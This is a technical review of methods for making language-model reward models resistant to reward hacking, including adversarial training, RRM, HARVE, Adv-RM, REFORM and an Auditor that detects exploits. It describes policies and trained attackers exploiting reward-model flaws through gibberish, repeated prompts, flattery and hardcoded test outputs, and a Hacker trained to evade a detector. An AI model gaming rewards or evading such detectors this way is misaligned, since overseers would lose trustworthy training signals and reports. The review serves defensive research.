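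Training against one attack did not always protect against others. Training on HotFlip swaps also helped against string edits, and training on string edits helped against HotFlip swaps to a lesser degree. But at its strongest setting, embedding perturbation raised the success rate of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 4.01%. Training on inserted sentences gave the reward models some protection against string edits, but it made one of the search-engine models in the same study slightly more vulnerable to those edits.

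The models in the table use a medium penalty, chosen mainly for low loss on unaltered pairs. With a much heavier penalty, HotFlip training cut the success rate of HotFlip swaps to 42.0% and of string edits to 30.3%, but masked-model swaps still succeeded 89.7% of the time. Accuracy stayed at 62.8%, so the added robustness reduced these reward models' accuracy very little, whereas CIFAR-10 classifiers lose more.

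Some of these successes may not be errors. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected response is a guide to building a generator of racial slurs. The reward model scored it above a refusal after 195 masked-model swaps to the guide's second half. By then that half was largely garbled warnings about harm and illegality, so the edits had arguably improved the response, although the guide's first five steps were intact. The rule that damage can't improve a response is less reliable after a search has made hundreds of meaningful edits than when the edits are small and meaningless.

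Testing with a short attack search can also exaggerate the benefit of training. On the search-engine model that Tamber and colleagues trained against string edits, training appeared to cut the attack's success rate by 63 points with a short search, but by only 22 points with the longer search used for the table. They didn't repeat the comparison on reward models, but a developer who tests a reward model with a short search could easily overestimate the benefit too.

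### Policies trained on the combined reward model

Edits to existing responses only approximate what a policy does, so Tamber and colleagues also trained policies with reinforcement learning. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reward models of the same size, and two KL penalty strengths. A language model then compared the policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders.

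| Comparison | KL penalty β | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined training against ordinary | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Combined training against ordinary | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| Combined training against the starting model | 0.01 | 57.5% | 4.1% | 38.4% |
| Ordinary reward model against the starting model | 0.01 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 39.2% |

The advantage over the ordinary reward model is statistically significant but small. At the lower penalty, the policy trained on the combined reward model won about 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model also clearly beat the starting model, so these runs had no collapse in quality for the robust reward model to prevent.

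Tamber and colleagues interpret the results as reduced reward hacking, partly because the policies trained on robust reward models had a lower KL divergence from the starting model. The combined reward model was also more accurate, scoring 67.8% on the two preference benchmarks compared with 66.9% for the ordinary one, which could be a simpler explanation. But a more heavily trained version scored only 67.1% and had a slightly higher loss on unaltered pairs than the ordinary model, yet its policies did about as well as those from the middle version. This suggests that robustness helped independently of accuracy. The evidence would be stronger if they had trained the policies long enough for the ordinary reward model to fail.

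### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Reward models can also err without any tampering, by learning to reward length or other features that have nothing to do with the prompt. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that ordinary training data can't expose this shortcut, because both responses in a pair always answer the same prompt. Their remedy is to add pairs with responses borrowed from other prompts, labelled by three rules:

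- If both responses were written for the prompt, the human label stands.
- If only one was, that one wins.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie.

Suppose three prompts ask how to boil an egg, mend a puncture and file a tax return. Each has two answers, and people preferred the longer one every time. For the egg prompt, the six answers make 15 pairs. One pair contains both egg answers and keeps its human label. Eight pairs match an egg answer with one borrowed from another prompt, and the egg answer is labelled the winner. The other six contain two borrowed answers and are labelled ties. The long tax answer now loses even to the short egg answer that people rejected, so length predicts the label much less well.

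This gives 14 new pairs for every original one, and most are too easy to teach the model anything. Liu, Xiong and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. About a third of that half remained, which took the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The filter resembles adversarial training because it selects examples the current model gets wrong, but it runs only once and picks from a fixed pool instead of searching for new failures.

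The new labels don't rule out a bias towards length. A reward model could score every off-topic response 0 and every on-topic response 10 plus a bonus for length. It would satisfy all the added labels and still prefer the longer of two on-topic answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that their data removes the influence of such features, but the proof doesn't seem to exclude this case. The argument for the method therefore has to rest on experiments.

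Their reward model reads two responses together and predicts which is better, instead of scoring each separately. The added pairs raised its average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same benchmark, from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from a category of deliberately tricky conversations, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%.

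The next table shows the results of using the reward models to select responses or train a policy. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers over GPT-4's, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The last three rows use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of its own responses ranked by the reward model. ODIN, an earlier method, separates only length from the rest of the reward.

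| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

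Going from 8 to 64 candidates raised the length-controlled win rate by about 4 points with the ordinary reward model and 15 with RRM. With DPO, ODIN, which corrects only for length, achieved nearly four-fifths of RRM's length-controlled gain. Leaving out the ties still gave a length-controlled win rate of 51.73%, so they contributed little.

A test with a planted cue gives better evidence that the method can remove features nobody has named. Liu, Xiong and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to some of a policy's responses at random and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary reward model favoured responses with the phrase much more than RRM did. However, the phrase was independent of the prompt, and training on responses borrowed from other prompts should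 expose that kind of cue. RRM has no similar way to correct for a confident factual error in a response written for the right prompt.

Later work has tried to cover that case too. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods like RRM, which weaken the influence of irrelevant features, from methods that strengthen the influence of relevant ones. It puts Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), in the second group. Crome generates new answers by changing the qualities that should determine the reward, and trains the reward model to respond to the change.

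### Consistent scores for paraphrases

A rewording that keeps the meaning should barely change the score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this with 28 changes to the prompts and responses in RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. They applied most of these to both responses in a pair, so the ranking should have stayed the same.

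Leading reward models often changed how they ranked responses when Wu and colleagues altered the test examples. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one follows a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The most accurate of seven scoring models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. None of the changes was designed to exploit a particular model, so a targeted attack would probably do more damage.

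To make a reward model more consistent, they had a language model paraphrase each training response and minimized

$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

Here *s* is the human rating, *ỹ* is now the paraphrase, and α is 10. This penalty applies to a score difference in either direction, whereas Tamber and colleagues' hinge penalty applies only when the altered text scores higher.

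The consistency penalty also differs from simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples. Suppose the rating is 3. One reward model gives the original 3 and the paraphrase 2, and another gives both 2. With the paraphrases as extra examples, the squared errors add up to 1 for the first model and 2 for the second, so training favours the first. With the consistency penalty, the losses are 10 and 1, so training favours the second, even though it scores both responses wrongly.

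That preference may explain why accuracy on the unaltered benchmark fell:

| Category | Original, ordinary | Original, consistent | Altered, ordinary | Altered, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasize how much the drop in accuracy from original to altered inputs shrank, for example from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary chat. But 3.1 points of that improvement come from lower accuracy on the originals. On safety, accuracy fell on both kinds of input, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals. In the other three categories, the consistent model was three to four points more accurate on altered inputs. Wu and colleagues argue that quirks such as the boxed answers had inflated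 the original scores, which is plausible for some categories but doesn't explain the loss on safety.

The consistent reward model also chose better responses, according to a language-model judge. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or when a policy was trained on those picks, the judge preferred the consistent model's results in up to 59% of cases. The same language model had written the paraphrases used in training, so the judge wasn't fully independent.

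Tamber and colleagues found that paraphrase training did almost nothing to stop their attacks, and they left it out of the combined method. Their results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. Wu and colleagues apply a fixed change and measure how often the ranking stays the same, while Tamber and colleagues search for a change that reverses it. An image classifier can similarly classify images with random noise correctly and still fail against PGD. Paraphrase training seems to make typical errors rarer without removing the ones a search can find.

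### Regularizing the scores

Reward models may be able to get some of the benefit of training on altered data without it. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, from about 0.05 at a gap of 3 to 0.002 at a gap of 6, so training keeps widening the gap even for pairs the model already ranks correctly. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute overoptimization mainly to the wide spread this produces in the size of the network's internal representations. They propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, which penalizes the model when the scores in a batch don't add up to zero.

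Scores of 9 and 7 give the same Bradley-Terry loss as scores of 1 and −1, but they add 16 to the batch total instead of 0. Another pair with very low scores could cancel this out in one batch, but not reliably, because batches are random. The penalty therefore gradually pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero. It doesn't discourage extreme scores that cancel within a pair, such as 50 and −50.

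Hong and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with their reward model made responses on AlpacaEval 2 about 40% shorter while raising the win rate by 7%. RRM, which was trained on more than three times as many pairs as the ordinary reward model, also led to a DPO policy that wrote shorter answers and won more often. The experiments used different models and data, so they don't show which method is better. Since both methods produced shorter answers that won more often, this result isn't specific evidence that adversarial data helps.

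### Editing the reward head

A reward model's last step is usually linear. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers *h*, its final hidden state, and the score is *w* · *h*, where *w* is a list of weights called the reward head. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change only these weights. The procedure needs matched pairs of a good answer and a "hacked" one with a specific flaw:

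1. For each reward model, find the three or four kinds of flaw that it handles worst.
2. For each kind, take the pairs in which it wrongly prefers the hacked answer.
3. Average the difference between the hidden states of the hacked and good answers. This gives one direction per kind of flaw.
4. Subtract from *w* its component along these directions, multiplied by a strength α.

Suppose the reward head is (2, 1), a good answer has the hidden state (1, 0) and its hacked version has (1, 1). The good answer scores 2 and the hacked one 3. The two hidden states differ only in the second number. With α at 1, the reward head becomes (2, 0) and both answers score 2. With α at 1.25, it becomes (2, −0.25), so the good answer still scores 2 but the hacked one scores 1.75.

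In general, an α of 1 makes the average score gap on the pairs used for the edit zero, and a larger α reverses it. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose values from 1.10 to 2.50 for their eight reward models. At 2.50, the reward model penalizes the flaw one and a half times as strongly as it used to reward it. A policy might then gain by overdoing the opposite. For example, if the reward model used to favour answers without caveats, the policy might add needless ones.

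RewardHackBench, built to test the method, has 1,203 pairs of answers. For 784 of them, on law, policy and compliance, a language model rewrote a good answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented court case or a missing part of a legal test, and law students reviewed the result. The flawed answers are almost exactly as long as the good ones, so length can't explain a wrong choice. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark. The eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but one did so in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed answer had lost its caveats.

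The table averages the paper's results for the eight models. Fine-tuning used 157 pairs from the benchmark and 785 general preference pairs.

| Reward models | Flaws chosen for editing | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 69.6% | 82.1% |
| Edited with HARVE | 86.2% | 80.9% |

HARVE did far better than fine-tuning on the chosen flaws and slightly worse on the others. In the paper's text, Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points over the original models on the chosen flaws, but their detailed results imply 24. They also write that HARVE improved all eight models on the other flaws, but the detailed results show that three got worse. Scores on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, rose for seven of the eight models, but the researchers took RM-Bench into account when they chose α, so it isn't a fully independent check.

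The comparison favors HARVE too much to show that editing beats adversarial training. The fine-tuning was light, with small add-on weights, a low learning rate and fewer than 200 updates. It also froze the reward head, the only part that HARVE changes. A fairer test would fine-tune the reward head as well and use many more hacked pairs.

HARVE also needs adversarial data, because it uses hacked answers to find its directions. It needs about nine misjudged pairs per flaw on average, and sometimes only three, so it takes little data to repair a flaw that developers have already identified. Liu, Bo and colleagues didn't train any policy against the edited reward models, so it's unknown whether the repair survives optimization.

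## Training reward models against a learned attacker

Typos, borrowed answers and rewritten flaws cover only the failures that developers thought to include. An older proposal was to have a program search for new ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) said a learning agent has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because the agent looks for any way to score well and the reward function cannot respond. The paper suggested making the reward function an agent too, so that it could look for situations that the trained system rates as high-reward but a person would rate as low.

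They added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks. They also suggested combining several reward functions, but warned that some bad behaviour might affect all of them in the same way. Both cautions apply to the methods developers later built.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) called it arguably one of the biggest open questions whether a better reward model can prevent such gaming in practice. The paper pointed out that an agent can't always give the reward model any input it likes, because it has to produce that input by acting in its environment. A language model isn't limited in this way, because its response is the input.

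### How Adv-RM finds and uses attacks

Bukharin and colleagues built a version of the 2016 proposal, called Adv-RM, in which a second reward model takes the place of the human labels. The attacker is a language model. It learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores well and the other scores badly. Write $R_1$ for the target's score and $R_2$ for the other model's score, after rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward is

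$$R_{adv}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold *T*(*x*) is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. *C* is a large constant that discourages responses below the threshold. The paper gives *C* as −25, but that would encourage such responses, so the intended value is presumably 25.

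The table works through four invented responses with λ at 10, *C* at 25 and a threshold of 0.

| Response | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 − 12 = −10.5 |
| Very good answer | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 − 10 = −6.0 |
| Gibberish that the target likes | 0.8 | −2.0 | 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 |
| Gibberish that neither likes | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 − 25 = −25.5 |

Only the third response exposes an error in the target, and it earns by far the most. Without the threshold, the last response would earn −0.5 + 30 = 29.5, and the attacker would learn to write text that the target already scores low. With λ at 1, the very good answer would earn 3.0 and the successful attack 2.8, so the attacker would look for responses that both models score highly but to different degrees. Bukharin and colleagues tested both changes. By their strict criterion, the full attack succeeded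 on 92.91% of training prompts, compared with 16.41% with λ at 1 and 0% without the threshold.

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Train the target and obtain a second reward model.
2. Train the attacker, and save the responses it writes along the way.
3. Keep a response only if the target scores it above the threshold and its value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy's responses.
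4. Pair each remaining response, as the rejected one, with an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target scores above average.
5. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
6. Attack the new reward model and repeat.

If the starting policy's responses in the example had an average $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ of 0 and a standard deviation of 9, the cutoff in step 3 would be about 17.6, and only the successful attack would pass. The target scores this attack at 0.8. If it scores the ordinary response paired with the attack at 0.4, the Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.91. If a new reward model scores the ordinary response at 0.4 and the attack at −1.6, the loss falls to about 0.13.

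No person or gold model checks the new pairs. Their labels assume that a response is bad if the second reward model scores it very low. This assumption held fairly well in a test with a gold model, where disagreement between the reward models had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold reward on the attacker's responses. The filter also matters, since the attack's success rate without it was 73.27%.

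### What the attacks found

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that had scored among the best on RewardBench. The table compares the attacker with an ordinary policy that they deliberately overtrained on the same reward model.

| Reward model | What it wrongly rewarded | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Overtrained policy, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
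| Skywork, 27 billion weights | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish inside a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Missing punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The attacker, with only 8 billion weights, could find errors even in a reward model more than 40 times its size. The errors were crude enough that any reader would notice them, but ordinary accuracy tests had missed them.

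Attacks transferred weakly or not at all between the reward models. This is partly due to the method, because the Llama-Nemotron model served as the second reward model in the attacks on the other two, and the attacker got a higher reward for responses that Llama-Nemotron scored low. Still, the flaws seem to differ between models, so a developer probably can't reuse one set of attacks to repair every reward model.

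### Longer training without a much higher peak

Bukharin and colleagues tested the Adv-RM reward models by training policies on them in two settings. In one, the Llama-Nemotron model supplied the preferences and served as the gold reward. The policies trained on Adv-RM reward models showed little reward hacking, but their best gold reward was only slightly higher than with ordinary reward models.

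The other setting used human preferences, with language models and the Llama-Nemotron reward model as judges. Policies trained with Adv-RM reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. RRM was a strong baseline, though its training was less stable.

A developer who already knows when to stop training would therefore gain little from Adv-RM. It reduces the damage from stopping late, which is valuable because gold rewards are expensive to measure. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, a smaller β makes the peak later and higher. With Adv-RM the peak came later but not higher, although the comparison is loose because the Adv-RM results are measured in training steps rather than KL divergence.

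The added pairs did little harm to accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The average RewardBench score rose from 83.29% to 83.99%, with a gain of almost three points on hard conversations and a loss of about one point on easy ones.

Policy performance was best with around 1,000 adversarial pairs, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits to the attacks because they are too alike. This is plausible, because an attacker trained by reinforcement learning gets no extra reward for finding a new flaw once it has found one that works on every prompt.

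### Errors that both reward models share

The attacker gets no reward for fooling both reward models. If a poor response scores 2 on each of them, the attacker's reward with λ at 10 is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18, so training steers the attacker away from that response. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss errors that both reward models make.

This is a serious limitation because reward models often learn the same errors from the same data. In the experiments with a gold model, the two reward models differed only in the order of their training comparisons. If people had preferred flattering answers in those comparisons, both models would have learned to reward flattery, and the attacker would not find this error however long it trained. Adv-RM is better suited to errors that arise by chance in one model, such as a high score for missing punctuation. A second reward model trained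 on different data should reveal more errors, but only where its own scores are accurate.

The second reward model can also be wrong when the target is right. Since λ is large, a good response that the second model badly underrates looks like a strong attack, and the procedure would label it as rejected. For the 340-billion-parameter model, human judges agreed with the intended label on 79% of the pairs. The judges could also call two responses similar, so the labels on the other 21% were at least doubtful, but not all backwards.

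### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer succeeded. But the attackers in these tests used the same method as those that produced the training data, so the result is no more reassuring than an image classifier's success against the single-step attack it trained on.

Adv-RM's attack could also stop working without the reward models becoming more accurate, because it depends on disagreement between two models' scores. If a developer retrains both models on the same adversarial pairs, they may start giving similar scores to responses that both overrate. The attacker would then lose its signal even though the errors remain. This would resemble gradient masking in image classifiers.

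The longer policy training runs are better evidence of robustness than the failed attacks. They are a more independent test, because the policy maximizes the reward without reference to a second model. But the policies started from the same 8-billion-weight language model as the attacker. A much more capable policy might find errors that this attacker couldn't, which is why Amodei and colleagues wanted the checking agent to be stronger than the agent it checks. The Llama-Nemotron model is also an imperfect gold reward, since the team's attack had shown that it rewards gibberish.

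### Other attackers and other sources of labels

Three later methods change the attacker, the source of the labels, or both. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, which steers a language model, one word at a time, towards responses that the reward model misjudges. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains an attacker and a reward model together on mathematics. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a separate network to detect exploits.

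| Method | Attacker | Source of labels | What learns from the attacks | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Second reward model | New reward model in each of two rounds | Policies train two to three times as long before declining |
| REFORM | Policy steered by the reward model | The kind of policy that wrote the response | New reward model, once | Smaller average loss of accuracy on altered responses |
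| Juneja | Generator that corrupts solution steps | Rule-based checker | The reward model, continuously | More accurate mathematical solutions |
| Beigi | Policy that also tries to evade detection | Task measurements and a formula | Separate detector | Less flattery, padding and cheating on code tests |

### Searching one word at a time

REFORM looks for errors in both directions, which sets it apart from the other three methods. To find poor responses that the reward model overrates, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a policy $\pi^-$ trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each position *i* in the response, the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the program picks the token *t* that maximizes

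$$R(x, y_{<i}\,t) + \alpha \log \pi^-(t \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far. The first term favours tokens that raise the reward, and the second keeps the text fluent. Take α at 0.5 and three candidate tokens that would bring the score to 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.001. Their totals are about −0.15, 0.30 and −2.35. The program chooses the second token, because the third scores higher but hardly fits the sentence.

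To find good responses that the reward model underrates, the program uses an ordinary aligned policy and picks tokens that lower the score. These errors matter too, because they lead training to discourage good responses.

Pathmanathan and Huang apply this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. They keep a new response if it is supposedly good but scores below the original rejected response, or supposedly bad but scores above the original preferred one. They then retrain the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs. One dataset grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, or two new pairs for each selected one, so either nearly every search succeeded or the count includes responses that the filter should have removed.

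The method's weak point is its labels, because it assumes that a policy trained on good answers still writes good answers when the program pushes it towards low scores. But the program may lower the score by making the answer worse, in which case the low score is correct and the new label is wrong. Pathmanathan and Huang had GPT-4 and Gemini check whether responses still belonged to their intended class, and they recommend collecting human labels where the budget allows.

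The new reward models were tested on four alterations written by another language model: padding, capital letters, repeated phrases and misspellings. On average, their accuracy fell less than that of an ordinary reward model or RRM, but it fell slightly more with capital letters. On unaltered pairs, accuracy went from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so those losses amount to about three and nine pairs, too few to establish a real decline.

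Policies trained on the new reward models wrote equally fluent and slightly less harmful responses. These results show that the method doesn't damage the reward model, but they are little evidence about overoptimization, because the reinforcement-learning runs used early stopping. The four alterations are also fixed in advance, so they don't test the reward model against a search for its failures. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim general robustness, and note that a search through text can't cover every possible failure.

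### Checking solution steps against a reference

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution instead of the whole response. Juneja and colleagues train one against a generator that rewrites a correct step from a textbook-style solution. The generator gets a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if it is wrong but the reward model rejects it, and −1 if it is still correct. The reward model gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Each model has 8 billion weights, and training alternates between them every five updates.

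One of their examples shows the attacks becoming more subtle. A die has faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After an odd roll, its odd numbers double, and after an even roll, its even numbers halve. The task is to find the chance of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found a chance of 2/6 after an odd first roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged the two with equal weight and got 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

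A program labels each new step by comparing it with the reference solution. It checks, among other things, whether the two are algebraically equivalent, give the same numbers and use consistent units. Unlike a second reward model, this checker doesn't share the target's learned biases. But it needs a reference solution and a task with exact rules, so it couldn't judge an essay. It may also mark a valid step as wrong if the step uses a different method from the reference.

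Training both networks at once is closer to adversarial training for images than two rounds of attack and retraining are. The reward model is continually trained on new attacks, and half its training examples come from current and past versions of the generator, so that it still resists old attacks. Training both at once is also less stable. In one test, removing two stabilizing techniques (a bonus for varied outputs and an optimizer designed for games) lowered solver accuracy from 85.2% to 78.4%.

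Juneja and colleagues also give a proof that training converges quickly to an equilibrium, but it assumes that a game is well behaved as a whole if each player's payoff is strongly concave in that player's own strategy. This isn't true in general. For example, if two players choose *x* and *y* and receive payoffs of −*x*²/2 + 2*xy* and −*y*²/2 + 2*xy*, each payoff is strongly concave in that player's own variable. But if both players follow their gradients from *x* = *y* = 0.1, both variables grow without limit. The evidence for stable training is therefore experimental.

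In their main test, Juneja and colleagues use the reward model to choose among several versions of each step written by a language model, the solver. They report an average gain of 3.4 points in solver accuracy over the best earlier process reward model, but averaging their detailed results for four solvers and five benchmarks gives about 2.3. The gain came from problems less like those used in training. On problems similar to the training ones, accuracy was the same or slightly lower for all four solvers.

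A second experiment used the reward model to train a 12-billion-parameter policy. The policy's accuracy on the familiar problems rose to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% when trained with the earlier reward model and 80.0% when rewarded only for correct final answers. This is encouraging because the policy solved more problems even while optimizing against the reward model, but accuracy measures the reward model's usefulness, not its resistance to attack. The reward model still accepted some solutions that applied a theorem whose conditions weren't met, a mistake the generator may rarely have made.

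### Detecting exploits instead of retraining

Beigi and colleagues train a policy called the Hacker against a fixed reward model, along with a detector called the Auditor. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's final hidden state and estimates the probability *A* that a response is genuine. The Hacker maximizes

$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty, so it has to score well without alerting the Auditor. As the Hacker finds ways around the Auditor, the Auditor trains on the responses it missed.

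The Auditor's genuine training examples are responses that people preferred and that also pass a task-specific check. Beigi and colleagues treat a response from the Hacker as an exploit if (1 − *C*)*G* is high. *G* measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. *C* is the cosine similarity between two directions in the reward model's hidden state, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the Hacker's.

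If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, then *G* is 2. If *C* is 0.9, the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the preferred response does, and the formula gives only 0.2. If *C* is 0.25, the formula gives 1.5, which suggests that the high score comes from something other than what people liked. An error that the reward model learned from the preference data could lie in the same direction as real quality, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss it.

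They then freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward *R* × *A*^γ, where *A* is the Auditor's probability that a response is genuine and γ is 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring responses, genuine ones had an average reward of 0.91 and an average Auditor probability of 0.89, while exploits averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, responses with those values would have final rewards of about 0.72 and 0.04. This works only if rewards are positive. Multiplying a reward of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08, which would favour the exploit. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix where zero lies, so a developer would have to put the scores on a positive scale first.

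The next table gives results for policies based on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Sycophancy is how often a policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming is how often it cheats on programming tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. The fourth column shows results for a reward model that Beigi and colleagues retrained on the Hacker's responses, without the Auditor.

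| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary reward model | Retrained on Hacker's responses | Adv-RM | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 72.8 | 78.6 |
| Response length, tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 198 | 157 |
| Code gaming | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 36.4% | 18.4% |
| Problems solved at first attempt | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 37.3% | 38.4% |

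Adv-RM reduced all three kinds of exploit here, but much less than the Auditor did. Beigi and colleagues attribute the smaller reduction to errors that Adv-RM's two reward models share. That fits the method's known weakness, though they didn't test the explanation separately. Retraining on the Hacker's responses did only four to five points better than Adv-RM on sycophancy and code gaming, so most of the Auditor's advantage seems to come from how it uses the attacks rather than from better attacks.

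Their explanation is that a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, while the Auditor keeps checking responses throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so a policy could learn to get around it too. A more likely reason is that detection is easier. The Auditor has to separate two groups of responses, while a retrained reward model must correct its errors and still rank everything else properly.

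The Auditor's accuracy is also uncertain. On high-scoring responses from the three tasks, it misclassified 4.4% to 8.6% of each group. With error rates that low, it would rank a random genuine response above a random exploit at least 85% of the time, but the paper reports only 79% to 84%. The figures presumably come from different test sets, and the Auditor must have done worse on one of them.

The Auditor also did worse on unfamiliar exploits. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on padding, or the reverse, it gave a correct ranking in 75% to 77% of cases. When either the training or the test involved code gaming, this fell to between 55% and 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The attacks generalized more easily. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%.

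### What a learned attacker costs

Bukharin and colleagues report 672 GPU-hours for two rounds of Adv-RM, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. An ordinary run spends 32 hours on the reward model and 192 on the policy. Each round of Adv-RM adds an attacker, which takes as many GPU-hours to train as a policy, and a new reward model. The total is 32 + 2 × (192 + 32) + 192 = 672. This total seems to leave out the second reward model, which would add at least 32 hours if the developer had to train one.

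Two attackers can expose only a few kinds of error, but more rounds would take a lot of compute. At the same rate, ten rounds would take 2,464 GPU-hours, 11 times as many as ordinary RLHF.

Training the process reward model took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for the earlier method it was tested against. Simultaneous training takes less compute here partly because the generator rewrites only one step and a program supplies the label. Beigi and colleagues report about 576 GPU-hours (72 hours on eight GPUs), but they used a different type of GPU from Adv-RM. REFORM doesn't need to train an attacker by reinforcement learning, but it needs a policy that writes bad answers, which developers can get by training or by steering an existing model.

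### Tests by other groups

The developers of each method designed and ran the tests in its paper. The only partly independent test is by Beigi and colleagues, who trained policies on an Adv-RM reward model. They found that Adv-RM reduced exploits on tasks its developers hadn't chosen. But they had a competing method, and they used ordinary policy training rather than an attack designed to defeat Adv-RM.

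An adaptive attacker would not require Adv-RM's two reward models to disagree. It could replace the second model with human ratings or an unrelated, stronger judge to find errors that both models share. Against REFORM, the attacker could train a policy by reinforcement learning instead of choosing one token at a time. Against the process reward model, a new generator could start from the finished network and concentrate on theorems whose conditions are not met.

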